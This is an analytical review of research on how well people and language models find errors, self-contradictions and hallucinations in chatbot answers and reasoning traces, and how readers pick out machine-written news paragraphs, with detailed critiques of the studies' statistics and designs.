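The solutions in the two student studies had at most seven steps, or about four on average in the GPT-5 traces. Models trained to reason at length write far more. *ReTrace* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) cites one small model that averaged more than 15,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on mathematics questions.

Reasoning traces can be hard to check for reasons besides their length. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users to find errors in a trace. The users complained of repetition, sudden jumps and corrections that made it hard to connect a conclusion with its premises. The corrections also weaken the case for looking only for the first mistake. In BIG-Bench Mistake, a reviewer can stop at the first mistake because later steps may depend on it. But a newer model may make a mistake and fix it ten steps later,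 in which case a different error caused the wrong answer.

Both groups of researchers built visual tools to help. Eighteen participants summarised a model's strategy better and with less effort using Felder and colleagues' diagrams than using the raw text, but understanding a strategy isn't the same as finding the mistake in it. Chen and colleagues' tool marks suspect steps in red and shows which later steps depend on them. Sixteen participants rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating errors, though this measures their opinion of the tool rather than how many errors they found.

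Reasoning traces can mislead readers who cannot check them. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) simulated this situation in a user study and found that traces made people more likely to accept the model's answer, whether it was right or wrong.

### Models looking for the same errors

In 2023, the best model that Tyen and colleagues tested, GPT-4, correctly located the first mistake, or correctly reported that there was none, in only 53% of traces. Later models did better on Park and colleagues' moral scenarios. Six of them, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, caught between 70% and 94% of the contradictions, so even the weakest matched the crowd workers. Missing steps were hardest for the models too, and they caught only 30% to 68% of them. In one comparison, adding a list of error types to the request raised the model's catch rate for missing steps from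 31% to 79% with no increase in false alarms.

False alarms were a bigger problem in other tests. In *C2-Faith* (2026), o4-mini, the best of three models, found the exact altered step in 68% of the chains that researchers had altered, but it also reported an error in 40% of the chains that had none. With a simple prompt, GPT-5 found 66% of the faulty sentences in Chen and colleagues' long traces, but only 43% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the figures are better read as a minimum for current performance.

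Chen and colleagues designed their own tool to miss as few faulty sentences as possible. It found 80% of them, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. Someone using it has far fewer sentences to read than in the full trace, but has to recognise that most of the flags are wrong.

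## What ordinary readers notice in chatbot answers

People who ask a chatbot about visas or bus refunds are reading for information, with no list of error types to check against, and will notice an error only if something in the answer seems odd to them. By contrast, reviewers who check a worked solution know that one of its steps may be wrong, and crowd workers who are given a list of error types know what kinds of mistake to look for.

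In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) asked what kinds of error people miss in chatbot answers, and why. They concluded that people recognise fewer errors when answers are more plausible and fluent. That may well be true, but their study was too small and changed too many things at once to establish it.

### Three evaluators, four chatbots

The evaluators were members of the research team, not the general public. The team consisted of four doctoral candidates and two professors who study communication technology. One member collected the answers and hid which chatbot had written each. Three evaluated the answers, and the other two judged the answers themselves before analysing what the evaluators had written.

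The answers came from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral. (One table in the paper lists Claude and Copilot instead of the last two, but the detailed results match the text.) Three rounds took place in 2025, each with new questions and a new form.

| Round | Questions for each chatbot | What the evaluators filled in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 about real events, such as the 2024 Olympics | Scores from 1 to 5 on 16 criteria, with explanations |
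| 2 | 7 everyday problems, such as a refund for a delayed bus | Scores from 1 to 5 on 20 questions, with explanations |
| 3 | 6 written to mislead, several about things that do not exist | Whether they noticed "any incorrect content, flaws or gaps", and a description |

Only the third round resembles reading without a list. The forms for the first two rounds named many possible faults, including contradictions.

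In the third round, the evaluators reported a problem in more than 55% of cases. Some of these reports were not about errors, so the figure is not a detection rate. One evaluator disliked that Gemini had used computer code to work out the area of a triangle. Another reported a fault in Le Chat's answer about an invented summit, although Le Chat had correctly said that the summit did not exist. The analysts also found problems that the evaluators had not reported.

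The answers about invented subjects show more clearly what readers notice. In an answer about an invented summit, Le Chat described a "UNESCO Charter on AI Education" that does not exist, and all three evaluators objected. Gemini described the outcomes of the same summit but cited credible documents on related topics, and not all the evaluators noticed the fabrication. Oliveira and colleagues think the references made the difference. That is reasonable, but two answers from different chatbots aren't enough to confirm it.

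### Contradictions that nobody reported

Several of the missed errors were contradictions or close to it. In the second round, DeepSeek wrote to a would-be immigrant that people currently enter Portugal with a job contract, then wrote that it was possible to enter on a job-seeker visa. None of the evaluators noticed, although the form included a question about contradictions. In the third round, nobody reported that DeepSeek's answer contained arguments for measures that would limit people's freedom and privacy, followed by a promise of "the welfare of the many without sacrificing individual freedoms".

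In the first round, Le Chat answered a traveller who wanted to see Japan's cherry blossom but could go only in mid-May. It suggested three blossom festivals that would already be over, and mentioned only at the end that the blossom has usually finished by mid-May. All the evaluators rated this answer relevant.

Some of these cases are debatable. An advocate of DeepSeek's measures could say that they restrict no meaningful freedom. The traveller eventually gets the correct information about the blossom. The visa case is the strongest because both statements are about the same rule.

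The evaluators rewarded length and the number of references. DeepSeek's answer about the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal was missing 48 of its sources but still received an average score close to 5. When an answer named one public health problem at the Olympics, as the question had asked, an evaluator complained that there had been several.

The sample is large enough to show that such misses happen, but not how often. Three academics who knew the purpose of the study, and who presumably read more carefully than most users, overlooked contradictions that needed no special knowledge to spot. If half of all readers would catch a particular contradiction, three independent readers would all miss it one time in eight, so a few such cases would turn up among 92 answers even if people were fairly good at this. Oliveira and colleagues don't report how many contradictions the answers contained,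 so the miss rate can't be calculated. The evaluators also complained of an overwhelming workload, which a person reading one answer for her own use doesn't have.

### Does fluent writing hide errors?

One argument is that fluency causes readers to miss errors. On this account, readers rarely check each claim, so they rely on signs that are easier to judge, such as tone, structure and length. When a person writes, these signs have some connection with knowing the subject, but a chatbot produces them whether or not it is right. A reader who trusts the answer will also fill in its gaps and reconcile its contradictions without noticing.

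Researchers could test whether fluency affects how many people catch an error by putting the same error into a fluent text and a clumsy one. Oliveira and colleagues did not vary or measure fluency. Their rounds differed in the questions, the form and the time of year, and they don't report the share of errors caught in each round. The decline in recognition is therefore their interpretation of the comments and scores.

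People might miss more errors in better answers for at least two other reasons. The remaining errors may be subtler. Kamoi and colleagues' trained academics, for example, missed a larger share of the errors in GPT-4's responses than in the weaker Llama 2's. Better answers may also be longer. When the evaluators asked about bus passengers' rights, Le Chat wrote 386 words and Gemini wrote 1,551. Length seems at least as likely as fluency to make people miss self-contradictions, because the contradictory statements can be further apart in a longer answer. Oliveira and colleagues suggest this in their notes on the visa answer.

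The best evidence that wording matters comes from a study by Park and colleagues, in which crowd workers flagged fewer reasoning chains when the text included phrases such as "without doubt". This is an effect of confident wording rather than fluency, since text can be fluent without sounding certain.

### What a list added for experts

If people miss errors because they aren't thinking about them, a list of possible errors should help. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, had ten scientists and engineers review answers first without such a list and then with one. These reviewers were far from lay readers, since each wrote twelve questions about three of their own papers. A system built on Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from 2023, retrieved passages from the papers and wrote the answers.

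In the first part of a two-hour session, the experts read the answers for the first time and said aloud what was wrong with them. In the second part, they checked the answers again using more than 30 questions based on error types that the researchers had identified earlier with other experts. One question was whether any parts of an answer contradicted each other.

The table shows, for some of these errors, how many experts reported each one. The last column seems to count only experts who had not already raised the error, since no row in the paper adds up to more than ten.

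| Error | Experts reporting it without the list | Further experts with the list |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreting the paper | 10 | 0 |
| Getting details wrong | 8 | 2 |
| Missing the main point | 8 | 1 |
| Self-contradiction | 5 | 0 |
| Leaving out references or source material | 2 | 3 |
| Inventing page, table or figure numbers | 1 | 2 |
| Inventing details of a citation | 1 | 8 |

Half the experts reported a self-contradiction without any help, and no more did so with the list. The list made the most difference for invented citation details, such as a wrong author or journal. The paper's text names only five experts who found these with the list, not eight, but even five would be the largest increase for any error type.

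The difference is probably due to how readers find each kind of error. They can see a contradiction in the answer itself, but they have to look up a journal name to find out that it was invented. Only one of the ten experts had set out to check the citations, and another noticed a mistake because it was in their own name. The list prompted the others to check citations, which they had not thought of doing. The question "Do any parts of the answer contradict each other?" gives a careful reader much less guidance.

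Checking an answer thoroughly for contradictions is also harder than checking a citation, which takes one search. In principle, it means comparing every pair of statements, and an answer with 20 statements has 190 pairs. The experts found the list tiring, so some may have answered the question about contradictions from memory.

These counts don't measure how many contradictions the experts missed. Each expert read a different set of answers, nobody made an answer key, and the five who reported no contradiction may have had none in their answers. All ten also used the list second, so they might have found some of the extra errors just by rereading. The study had only one group and one order, so it can't separate the effect of the list from the effect of rereading.

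Expertise mattered a great deal for other errors. Asked what a diffractive optic is, the system said that it changes light through reflection, refraction, absorption and diffusion. An expert pointed out that it works by diffraction, as the name suggests. Most lay readers would have accepted the list of impressive-sounding terms. They would have had a much better chance of noticing a contradiction, so it is surprising that Oliveira and colleagues' evaluators missed some.

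### The cues people say they use

Surveys can reach many more people, but they record what respondents remember noticing. A person can't report an error that she never saw.

For *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany, Switzerland or Austria, between December 2024 and January 2025. They asked about hallucinations, meaning output that is plausible but false. Among the 187 who used language models, 68% said they had come across hallucinations, 18% said they had not and 14% were unsure. One of the unsure respondents wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected," and the 18% could also have come across hallucinations without noticing them.

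Of those who had come across hallucinations, 58% said they recognised them mainly by the poor quality of the content. Another 5%, or about six people, mentioned intuition or common sense. "Poor quality" could mean a false date, a contradiction or a badly written paragraph, so the 58% figure gives little information about which errors people can find. One respondent was slightly more specific and described answers as "inconsistent or simply wrong".

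Shoufan and Esmaeil (2026), in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective*, asked 63 final-year computer engineering students open questions and sorted their replies by theme. The students made 96 usable comments about how they identify hallucinations. In 46% of these, they described checking the answer, usually against lecture slides, a textbook or a search, or by running the model's code. The rest were about the impression the answer made. In slightly less than half of those, students called the answer inconsistent, illogical or unexpected.

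An answer that contradicts itself is faulty whatever the reader believes, but an answer she didn't expect may be correct. Shoufan and Esmaeil warn that students who rely on their impressions may catch errors that conflict with their beliefs and accept errors that agree with them.

Some students ask the same question again and assume the model is guessing if the answer changes. Mündler and colleagues' automatic detector is based on the same idea. This check can miss an error if the model repeats it.

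The cues that people report don't always match what they do. Nearly a fifth of the students' comments about impressions concerned coverage, including answers that were too long, too general or too detailed. One student was suspicious of "over explaining something simple". But Oliveira and colleagues' evaluators tended to give long answers higher scores. When commenting on what goes wrong, the students mentioned false citations most often, in nearly a quarter of their comments. Yet nine out of ten of Martin-Boyle and colleagues' experts did not set out to check citations. The students may be remembering times when they needed a source and couldn't find it.

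People's accounts of how often they check answers are also doubtful. In Ryser and colleagues' survey, 38% said they always verify what a language model tells them, 51% said they sometimes do and 11% said they never do. Yet some of those who said they always verify also said they relied on the model's summaries without checking them.

Ryser and colleagues advise users to use intuition in their judgment, particularly when they can't verify an answer. Their survey provides no evidence that this works, since they did not test whether anyone could tell true answers from false ones by intuition. Shoufan and Esmaeil did not measure detection either. They note that many students in their results rely on whether an answer makes sense, even though students also say that wrong answers can be very convincing.

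### When an explanation contradicts its answer

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) examines how readers respond to contradictory answers. The researchers first observed 16 people using ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions while thinking aloud. ChatGPT's first response was wrong in 13 cases, and in nine of them the participant ended up agreeing with it.

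Some participants did notice inconsistencies and followed them up. One wanted to know whether Tesla had introduced its first car before Dropbox was founded. ChatGPT dated the car to 2008 and later changed the date to 2006. The participant asked about the individual facts over three more rounds and arrived at the correct answer.

The researchers then ran an experiment with 308 adults in the United States. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a response from "Theta", a fictional AI system. Participants did not know that Theta was right half the time. Its response was an answer alone, an answer with a paragraph of explanation, an answer with three links to sources, or an answer with both. Participants could open the links but were not supposed to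 search for themselves.

Explanations made people agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Without links, adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers from 67% to 78%, and with wrong answers from 78% to 83%. People agreed more with the wrong answers because the researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong. Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each response justified its answer. Without links, explanations of right answers averaged 5.52 and explanations of wrong answers averaged 5.51.

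Those two ratings support part of the argument about fluency. ChatGPT wrote both sets of explanations in the same style and to the same length limit, and readers found them equally convincing. With links, right answers were rated slightly higher than wrong ones (5.99 versus 5.44), perhaps because some people opened the sources and found a conflict.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted the answer. One answer was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the share about half. Another was that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, but the explanation gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. The third was that the platypus is the only mammal that doesn't give birth to live young, but the explanation mentioned echidnas as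 another.

| Theta's response, when its answer was wrong | Times shown | Participants agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with a consistent explanation | 461 | 83.3% |
| Answer without an explanation | 616 | about 73% |
| Answer with a contradictory explanation | 155 | 69.7% |

Readers therefore relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted it. Agreement was 13.6 percentage points lower than with a consistent explanation, and a difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.002). The plausible range is about 6 to 22 points if every response is treated as independent. There were only two possible answers, so disagreeing with a wrong answer meant giving the right one, and accuracy rose from 16.7% to 30.3%.

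Kim and colleagues also describe agreement as lower with a contradictory explanation than with no explanation, but the gap is only about 3.5 points and could easily be chance. A more cautious reading is that the contradiction cancelled the extra trust that an explanation brings, without clearly making people more suspicious than they would have been of the answer alone.

The comparison is weaker because the researchers had not planned the contradictions. The contradictory explanations all came from three questions, and the consistent ones came from the other nine. Perhaps more people already knew about echidnas, or had doubts about Brazil. The researchers compared plain averages without adjusting for the question. A stronger test would show everyone the same wrong answer and add the contradictory sentence for only half of them.

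These contradictions were also unusually helpful, because in each case the conflicting detail pointed to the right answer. A reader could choose the lungs from 64% and 83% without considering whether Theta had contradicted itself. Many contradictions don't point to the right answer. In the pairs Mündler and colleagues collected from ChatGPT, both statements were usually false.

### Noticing and rejecting

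Even with these contradictions to help them, seven out of ten participants accepted the wrong answer. They either missed the contradiction or noticed it and agreed anyway. Kim and colleagues expected most people to be able to notice it, because the explanations were under 180 words and needed no special knowledge, but they did not ask participants whether they had.

The results fit a wide range of possibilities. Suppose that readers who don't notice the contradiction reject the answer 16.7% of the time, like those who saw a consistent explanation. Let n be the share of readers who notice, and r the share of those who then reject the answer. The overall rejection rate of 30.3% gives:

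0.303 = n × r + (1 − n) × 0.167

The estimated share of readers who noticed the contradiction depends on how many of those who noticed it rejected the answer. If all of them did, 16% of readers noticed, and if half did, 41% noticed. If every reader noticed, 30% rejected the answer. In the final questionnaire, 19 participants said they had disagreed with Theta when it contradicted itself, so at least that many noticed, but others may have noticed without mentioning it.

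Kim and colleagues suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. Highlighting could prevent most of the mistakes if only 16% of readers notice a contradiction and all of them act on it. If all readers already notice, it would achieve almost nothing, and they would need help working out which statement to believe.

A reader can notice a contradiction and still sensibly accept the answer. The false statement may be only a detail. For example, someone confident that most South Americans live in Brazil could conclude that Theta had got a population figure wrong. A right answer can also come with a faulty explanation, as in the word-sorting trace where a word disappeared and came back, so a reader who rejected every answer with a contradiction would reject some right ones. Kim and colleagues could not measure how often this would happen, because none of their explanations for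 right answers contained a contradiction.

A person may also fail to act on a contradiction because she has no better answer. The participant with the Tesla question could keep asking until the dates made sense. In the experiment, people could write down a follow-up question but got no reply, so they had to choose between Theta's answer and their own guess on a subject where most people guess wrong.

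The results for the links also suggest that noticing may not be enough. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened at least one source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but did not open them. The sources were mostly accurate and relevant, yet participants who opened them still usually gave the wrong answer. Some probably glanced at the page and missed the relevant line. Most participants (189 of 308) did not open any links.

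Rejecting an answer also does not mean that the reader has found an error. In the final questionnaire, 28 participants said they had gone against Theta when it gave no explanation, and 29 when it gave no sources. Because they were reacting to what the response lacked, they would have rejected correct answers too. Agreement with a chatbot is therefore a poor measure of how many errors people spot, although it is a good measure of how far they rely on it.

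People's beliefs about chatbots may affect how they treat contradictions. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) describes another experiment with Theta, in which participants watched videos about language models. The researchers found no evidence that people relied on Theta more when it was correct, but the consistency of its responses did affect their reliance. The videos made little difference overall, although people who had watched one that presented language models as machines relied less on inconsistent responses. They may have noticed more of the inconsistencies or been less willing to excuse them.

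## Reasons given alone and in teams for calling a passage machine-written

Kim and colleagues' participants worked alone and could reject an answer without naming an error in it. Uchendu and colleagues asked people to pick the machine-written paragraph in a news article and give their reasons. They compared people who worked alone with those who saw other people's votes or talked to them. A pick was correct if a machine had written the paragraph, whether or not it contained an error.

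The study first appeared as *Understanding Individual and Team-based Human Factors in Detecting Deepfake Texts* (2023). Uchendu's doctoral dissertation, *Reverse Turing Test in the Age of Deepfake Texts* (2023), reanalysed the same data and added results from crowd workers who wrote out their reasons.

### Fifty altered news articles

The researchers took the first three paragraphs of 50 news articles, mostly about politics, from outlets such as CNN and the Washington Post. In each article, they replaced one paragraph, chosen at random, with text from the largest version of GPT-2. The model continued from the headline to replace a first paragraph, and from the preceding paragraph to replace a later one. GPT-2 produced several paragraphs each time, so a second model, BERT, selected the one that seemed most likely to come next. The finished articles averaged nine sentences and about 126 words.

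The position of GPT-2's paragraph was drawn at random, and it happened to come first in 23 articles, second in 16 and third in 11. Participants didn't know this, but a tendency to suspect the first paragraph would have helped them. Someone who always chose it would have been right 46% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

Participants also ticked one or more reasons for their choice, from a list that drew on Scarecrow and an earlier guessing game. The seven reasons were grammatical issues, repetition, lack of common sense, logical errors, contradicting previous sentences, lack of creativity, and erratic writing, which the researchers call a problem of coherence. Participants could also tick "other".

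### Votes for crowd workers, video calls for writers

The researchers recruited 240 lay reviewers on Amazon Mechanical Turk and divided them into two groups. The first group worked alone, while the second also saw how the first had voted on each article. The workers practised on an example with instant feedback before starting. They had to spend at least a minute on each article and earned $0.60 for it, or $1.20 if they were right.

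The experts were 18 Upwork freelancers, all native English speakers with degrees, chosen for skills such as editing and copywriting. They charged $25 to $35 an hour. Each had a week to judge the articles alone. The researchers then randomly assigned them to six groups of three, and each group did the task together over Zoom with a researcher moderating. The meetings lasted an hour and a half to three hours, or roughly two to three and a half minutes per article.

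Uchendu and colleagues call both arrangements collaboration, but only the experts talked to each other, so the study provides no direct evidence about what lay reviewers do in a discussion. A follow-up, *Collaborative Evaluation of Deepfake Text with Deliberation-Enhancing Dialogue Systems* (2025), added a chatbot to live group discussions.

### How much the picks improved

| Participants | Right picks alone | Right picks in the team condition | Paired test | Unpaired test |
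|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers (saw votes) | 44.99% | 51.35% | p = 0.054 | p = 0.187 |
| Writing experts (discussed) | 56.11% | 68.87% | p = 0.00001 | p = 0.008 |

Everyone beat random guessing, although lone crowd workers did slightly worse than someone who always chose the first paragraph.

The paired tests come from the paper and the unpaired ones from the dissertation. A paired test suits these data better because both conditions used the same 50 articles. It compares each article's scores in the two conditions, so differences in difficulty between articles cancel out. On either test, the choice of articles is unlikely to explain the experts' improvement. The crowd workers' improvement is less certain, but it is more convincing given a similar gain among the crowd workers who wrote out their reasons, who scored 51.97% when they saw votes and 45.92% when they didn't.

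Discussion may explain only part of the experts' gain. Uchendu and colleagues compared teams with the average individual, and a team of three can beat its average member just by voting. With three paragraphs to choose from, this can happen even if each member is usually wrong, because the wrong votes can split between the other two.

If three experts voted independently, without discussion, and each was right 56.11% of the time, their combined vote would be right 65% of the time. At least two of them would be right in 59% of cases. In another 16%, one would be right and the other two would choose different wrong paragraphs, and a random tie-break would get a third of those cases right.

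The real figure was probably lower, because experts are likely to misjudge the same articles. If they were right 90% of the time on half the articles and 22% of the time on the other half, their average would still be 56%, but voting would get only 58% right. Discussion could therefore have added between about four points and most of the 12.76-point gain. The experts had already judged the articles alone, so counting each trio's original votes would have shown how much discussion added.

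### Logical errors and contradictions as reasons

The table shows how often each group cited the two reasons that matter most here, as a percentage of all its answers.

| Group | Logical error, right picks | Logical error, wrong picks | Self-contradiction, right picks | Self-contradiction, wrong picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers alone | 11.64% | 18.54% | 9.35% | 18.01% |
| Crowd workers who saw votes | 10.24% | 7.70% | 5.57% | 6.70% |
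| Experts alone | 7.78% | 3.89% | 7.67% | 6.56% |
| Expert teams | 14.40% | 4.00% | 14.80% | 3.60% |

In a dissertation, Uchendu hypothesized that experts would focus on deeper problems such as logical fallacies, and non-experts on surface problems such as grammar. Among people working alone, both groups cited grammar in about 30% of answers. But the non-experts, who were crowd workers, cited logical errors in 30% of their answers and self-contradiction in 27%, compared with 12% and 14% for experts. The crowd workers tended to call the wrong paragraphs illogical, however.

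Crowd workers who saw votes were much less likely to cite self-contradiction or logical errors as a reason for a wrong pick. This was partly because they made fewer wrong picks, but they also cited these reasons for a smaller share of their wrong picks. The share fell from 33% to 14% for self-contradiction and from 34% to 16% for logical errors.

Citations of self-contradiction also fell in right picks, from 9.35% to 5.57%, though this could be chance (p = 0.077). Citations of grammar in right picks rose from 14% to 23%. The votes may have helped people discard mistaken accusations. Someone who thinks paragraph 3 contradicts paragraph 2, and then sees that hardly anyone chose paragraph 3, might reread it and realise that it doesn't. But this would not explain a fall in right picks. The changes could also have happened because workers followed the crowd to a paragraph and then ticked whichever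 reason was easiest to defend. The people who saw votes were different workers from those who hadn't, so these figures can't show whether any individual changed her mind.

The reasons that workers wrote themselves also cast doubt on whether seeing votes made lay reviewers much less likely to make mistaken claims about logic. Researchers sorted these reasons into "low-level" ones about form, such as grammar and repetition, "high-level" ones about meaning, such as contradictions and factual mistakes, and mixtures of both. Wrong picks with a purely high-level reason made up 25.75% of answers from people working alone and 24% from those who saw votes. The high-level category is broad, so it could hide a fall in mistaken claims of contradiction, but a large fall would probably have produced a bigger drop.

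When they picked correctly, expert teams cited logical errors and self-contradiction each about twice as often as lone experts did. When they picked wrongly, teams cited logical errors about as often as lone experts and self-contradiction less often. Discussion seems to have helped, with one member pointing out a contradiction and the others confirming it.

Most of the doubling, however, came from teams giving more reasons of nearly every kind. Teams made 23% more right picks than individuals and ticked an average of 2.1 reasons for each, compared with 1.6. As a share of all reasons given for right picks, self-contradiction was only slightly higher for teams (10.1%) than for individuals (8.6%), as were logical errors (9.8% compared with 8.8%). Lack of common sense increased more, from 14.6% for individuals to 19.2% for teams.

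Three people filling in one form naturally list more reasons than one person does. The longer list may be useful because colleagues make it more complete, but it is weaker evidence that discussion makes people better at spotting contradictions in particular.

### How often a cited reason went with a right pick

A more direct question is how often people were right when they cited a given reason. Uchendu and colleagues don't report this, but their percentages are enough to calculate it. If R is the percentage of answers that cited the reason and were right, and W the percentage that cited it and were wrong, the share is:

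R / (R + W)

For self-contradiction among lone crowd workers, this is 9.35 / (9.35 + 18.01), or 34%.

The calculation works only if R and W are percentages of the same total. For lone experts, they clearly are, because 18 people judging 50 articles give 900 answers, and all 16 percentages for lone experts correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 900. For example, 7.78% is 70 answers.

The percentages for right picks are probably percentages of all answers rather than of right picks. For crowd workers who worked alone, they add up to only 78. If they were percentages of right picks, at least a fifth of those picks would have had no reason, which is unlikely because the form asked for one. The same reasoning applies to workers who saw votes.

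Six teams and 50 articles should give 300 answers, but most of the team percentages correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 250, so one team's answers may be missing for most articles. When Uchendu sorted the teams' answers into low-level, high-level and mixed reasons, the right and wrong picks together came to 99% of answers, so these percentages again seem to be shares of all answers.

| Group | Right when citing a logical error | Right when citing self-contradiction | Right overall |
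|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers alone | 39% | 34% | 45% |
| Crowd workers who saw votes | 57% | 45% | 51% |
| Experts alone | 67% | 54% | 56% |
| Expert teams | 78% | 80% | 69% |

When lone crowd workers cited self-contradiction, they picked the machine-written passage about as accurately as by random guessing. They did better when they didn't cite it, picking correctly 49% of the time. Lone experts did about as well when they cited it as they did overall. Only expert teams made noticeably better picks when they cited it.

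Teams were right 80% of the time when they cited self-contradiction, but that figure is based on few cases. If there were 250 team answers, 46 cited self-contradiction, and 37 of those were right. Treating these answers as independent gives a plausible range of 67% to 89%, which includes the teams' overall accuracy of 69%. The improvement over the 54% for experts working alone is too large to dismiss as chance, but teams were more accurate whatever reason they gave. When they cited grammar, for example, they were right 67% of the time, compared with 52% for experts working alone.

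### What a ticked reason shows about noticing an error

Nobody checked the 50 articles for logical errors or contradictions, so there is no way to count missed errors or false alarms. A ticked reason shows how a reviewer justified a choice. The reviewer may have found a real error, misread a sound sentence, or chosen a paragraph on instinct and then picked a fitting reason from the list.

The list of reasons may have led some reviewers to choose the wrong category. Experts working alone chose "other" in 19% of their answers, most often to say that a paragraph went off topic. No crowd worker chose it, possibly because their form had no space for an explanation. Crowd workers who noticed the same problem may have chosen "contains logical errors" or "contradicts previous sentences" instead.

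The way the researchers built the articles could also lead readers to choose the wrong paragraph. They gave GPT-2 some of the text before the gap it was filling but none of the text after it. Suppose that a journalist's second paragraph reported that a bill had failed, and GPT-2 replaced it with one in which the bill passed by one vote. If the journalist's third paragraph then mentioned the bill's defeat, a careful reader would notice that it "contradicts previous sentences" and wrongly choose it as the machine-written one.

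This could have happened in any of the 39 articles where a journalist's paragraph followed the machine's. In the 23 where GPT-2 wrote the opening paragraph, there was no earlier paragraph to contradict, so only a contradiction within that paragraph could have fitted the description and led reviewers to the right choice. The 34% for crowd workers working alone may therefore understate how many of the contradictions they cited were real. Noticing that two paragraphs conflict is a different skill from working out which one the machine wrote. Experts may have been better at the second, and discussion would help with it.

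A similar game without this problem produced better results for contradictions. In *Real or Fake Text?*, Dugan, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) showed university students a passage one sentence at a time. Each passage began with human writing, and in most of them a model, usually a version of GPT-2, wrote the rest. Students had to identify the first machine-written sentence and could give a reason. They earned five points for the exact sentence, one point fewer for each sentence they were late, and nothing if they were early.

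The average score was 2.08, while random guessing would have earned 1.31. Students who cited a contradiction, irrelevance or a lack of common sense averaged between 2.53 and 2.57, the highest of any reasons. Those who cited grammar averaged 1.78, the lowest. In this game, human text never follows machine text, so a sentence that contradicts something earlier is either machine-written or a human author's mistake. This makes a real contradiction a good clue.

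The comparison shows that a reason's usefulness as a clue depends on how the researchers assembled the text, as well as on who is reading it. It doesn't prove that the order of paragraphs caused the crowd workers' poor results, because Dugan and colleagues' players were taking an advanced course in artificial intelligence, and some had a detailed guide to spotting machine text and earned course credit for their scores. They also read some recipes, where contradictions can be obvious, such as a step that adds cream when the ingredients include none.

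### Other explanations for the teams' results

The experts had probably seen the articles before they met. According to Uchendu's dissertation, they did the task alone and later performed "the same task" in groups. The researchers didn't share the answers, so the experts couldn't just remember which paragraph was right. But a second reading gives people another chance to notice a contradiction, and the experts had already thought about their reasons before meeting. The researchers could have measured how much of the gain came from rereading by having some experts judge the articles twice on their own.

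The comparison between experts and crowd workers is also hard to interpret because the two groups differed in several ways at once. Experts had more writing experience, were paid more and talked to each other. The researchers acknowledge that the pay and the kind of collaboration may have contributed to the gap, but they suggest that experts gained more partly because they could use their knowledge more efficiently together. Testing that would require lay reviewers who talked and experts who only saw votes. Without such a test, the experts' larger gain could be due entirely to conversation, and lay reviewers might have gained just as much from talking.

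The table of reasons also involves 30 significance tests, which compare people alone with the team condition for each reason, separately for right and wrong picks. If there were no real differences, one or two p-values would be expected to fall below 0.05 by chance. Fourteen did, so chance doesn't explain the whole pattern, but it could explain some of the weaker results.

A strict correction for multiple testing divides 0.05 by the number of tests, which lowers the significance threshold to about 0.0017. The crowd workers' reduced use of both reasons in wrong picks is still clearly significant. In right picks, the increase in how often expert teams cited self-contradiction is narrowly significant (p = 0.001), but the increase for logical errors falls just short (p = 0.002). In the dissertation's unpaired tests, the p values for these two increases are 0.011 and 0.006, so neither is significant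 after the correction.

These tests treat the 50 articles as the sample, so they address whether the same participants would produce similar results on other articles, not whether other experts would. With only six teams, one team that was unusually good at arguing about contradictions could have raised the average considerably.

Some of the paper's conclusions about individual reasons also go further than the data. Uchendu and colleagues call logical errors a possible "weak predictor" of machine text because expert teams cited them more often than individuals did, in both right and wrong picks. But in wrong picks the rate barely changed, from 3.89% for individuals to 4.00% for teams (p = 0.938). When expert teams cited a logical error, they were right about as often as when they cited self-contradiction, and lone experts were right more often (67% compared with 54%).

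The researchers conclude the opposite about self-contradiction and coherence, calling both strong indicators. They cite the low p values for experts' right picks as confirmation. But those p values measure how far teams differed from individuals in citing a reason, and teams could cite a reason much more often without it being a reliable sign of machine writing. When experts cited lack of common sense, they were right 80% of the time alone and 83% in teams, which made it their best clue. For coherence, the figures were 60% and 78%.

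The dissertation argues that problems such as self-contradiction are hard to detect and need advanced linguistic skills. That may be true of some logical errors, but comparing two statements about the same vote in a nine-sentence article takes little more than attention. The crowd workers readily cited contradictions, which suggests they were at least looking for them. They seem to have lacked a way to check a suspicion before acting on it, or to decide which of two conflicting paragraphs didn't belong.

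### Whether the reasons still work on newer text

Uchendu and colleagues defended using GPT-2 by citing earlier findings that people detected its text about as well as GPT-3's. Models have improved much since then, and lay readers now struggle with a simpler version of the task. In *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected judgments from 1,054 people on news text by journalists and six language models, and found that participants could not reliably tell the journalists' text from the models'.

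A background in writing may no longer be enough either. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired freelancers to judge whether whole articles were written by a person or a machine. Four rarely used language models, or used them only for things other than writing. These four confidently called 57% of GPT-4o's articles machine-written, but also 52% of the human ones. One was a professional writer and another a copywriter and English tutor, and both might well have qualified as experts in the 2023 study. Four people are too few to settle the question, but their results suggest that familiarity with machine text matters more than skill with language.

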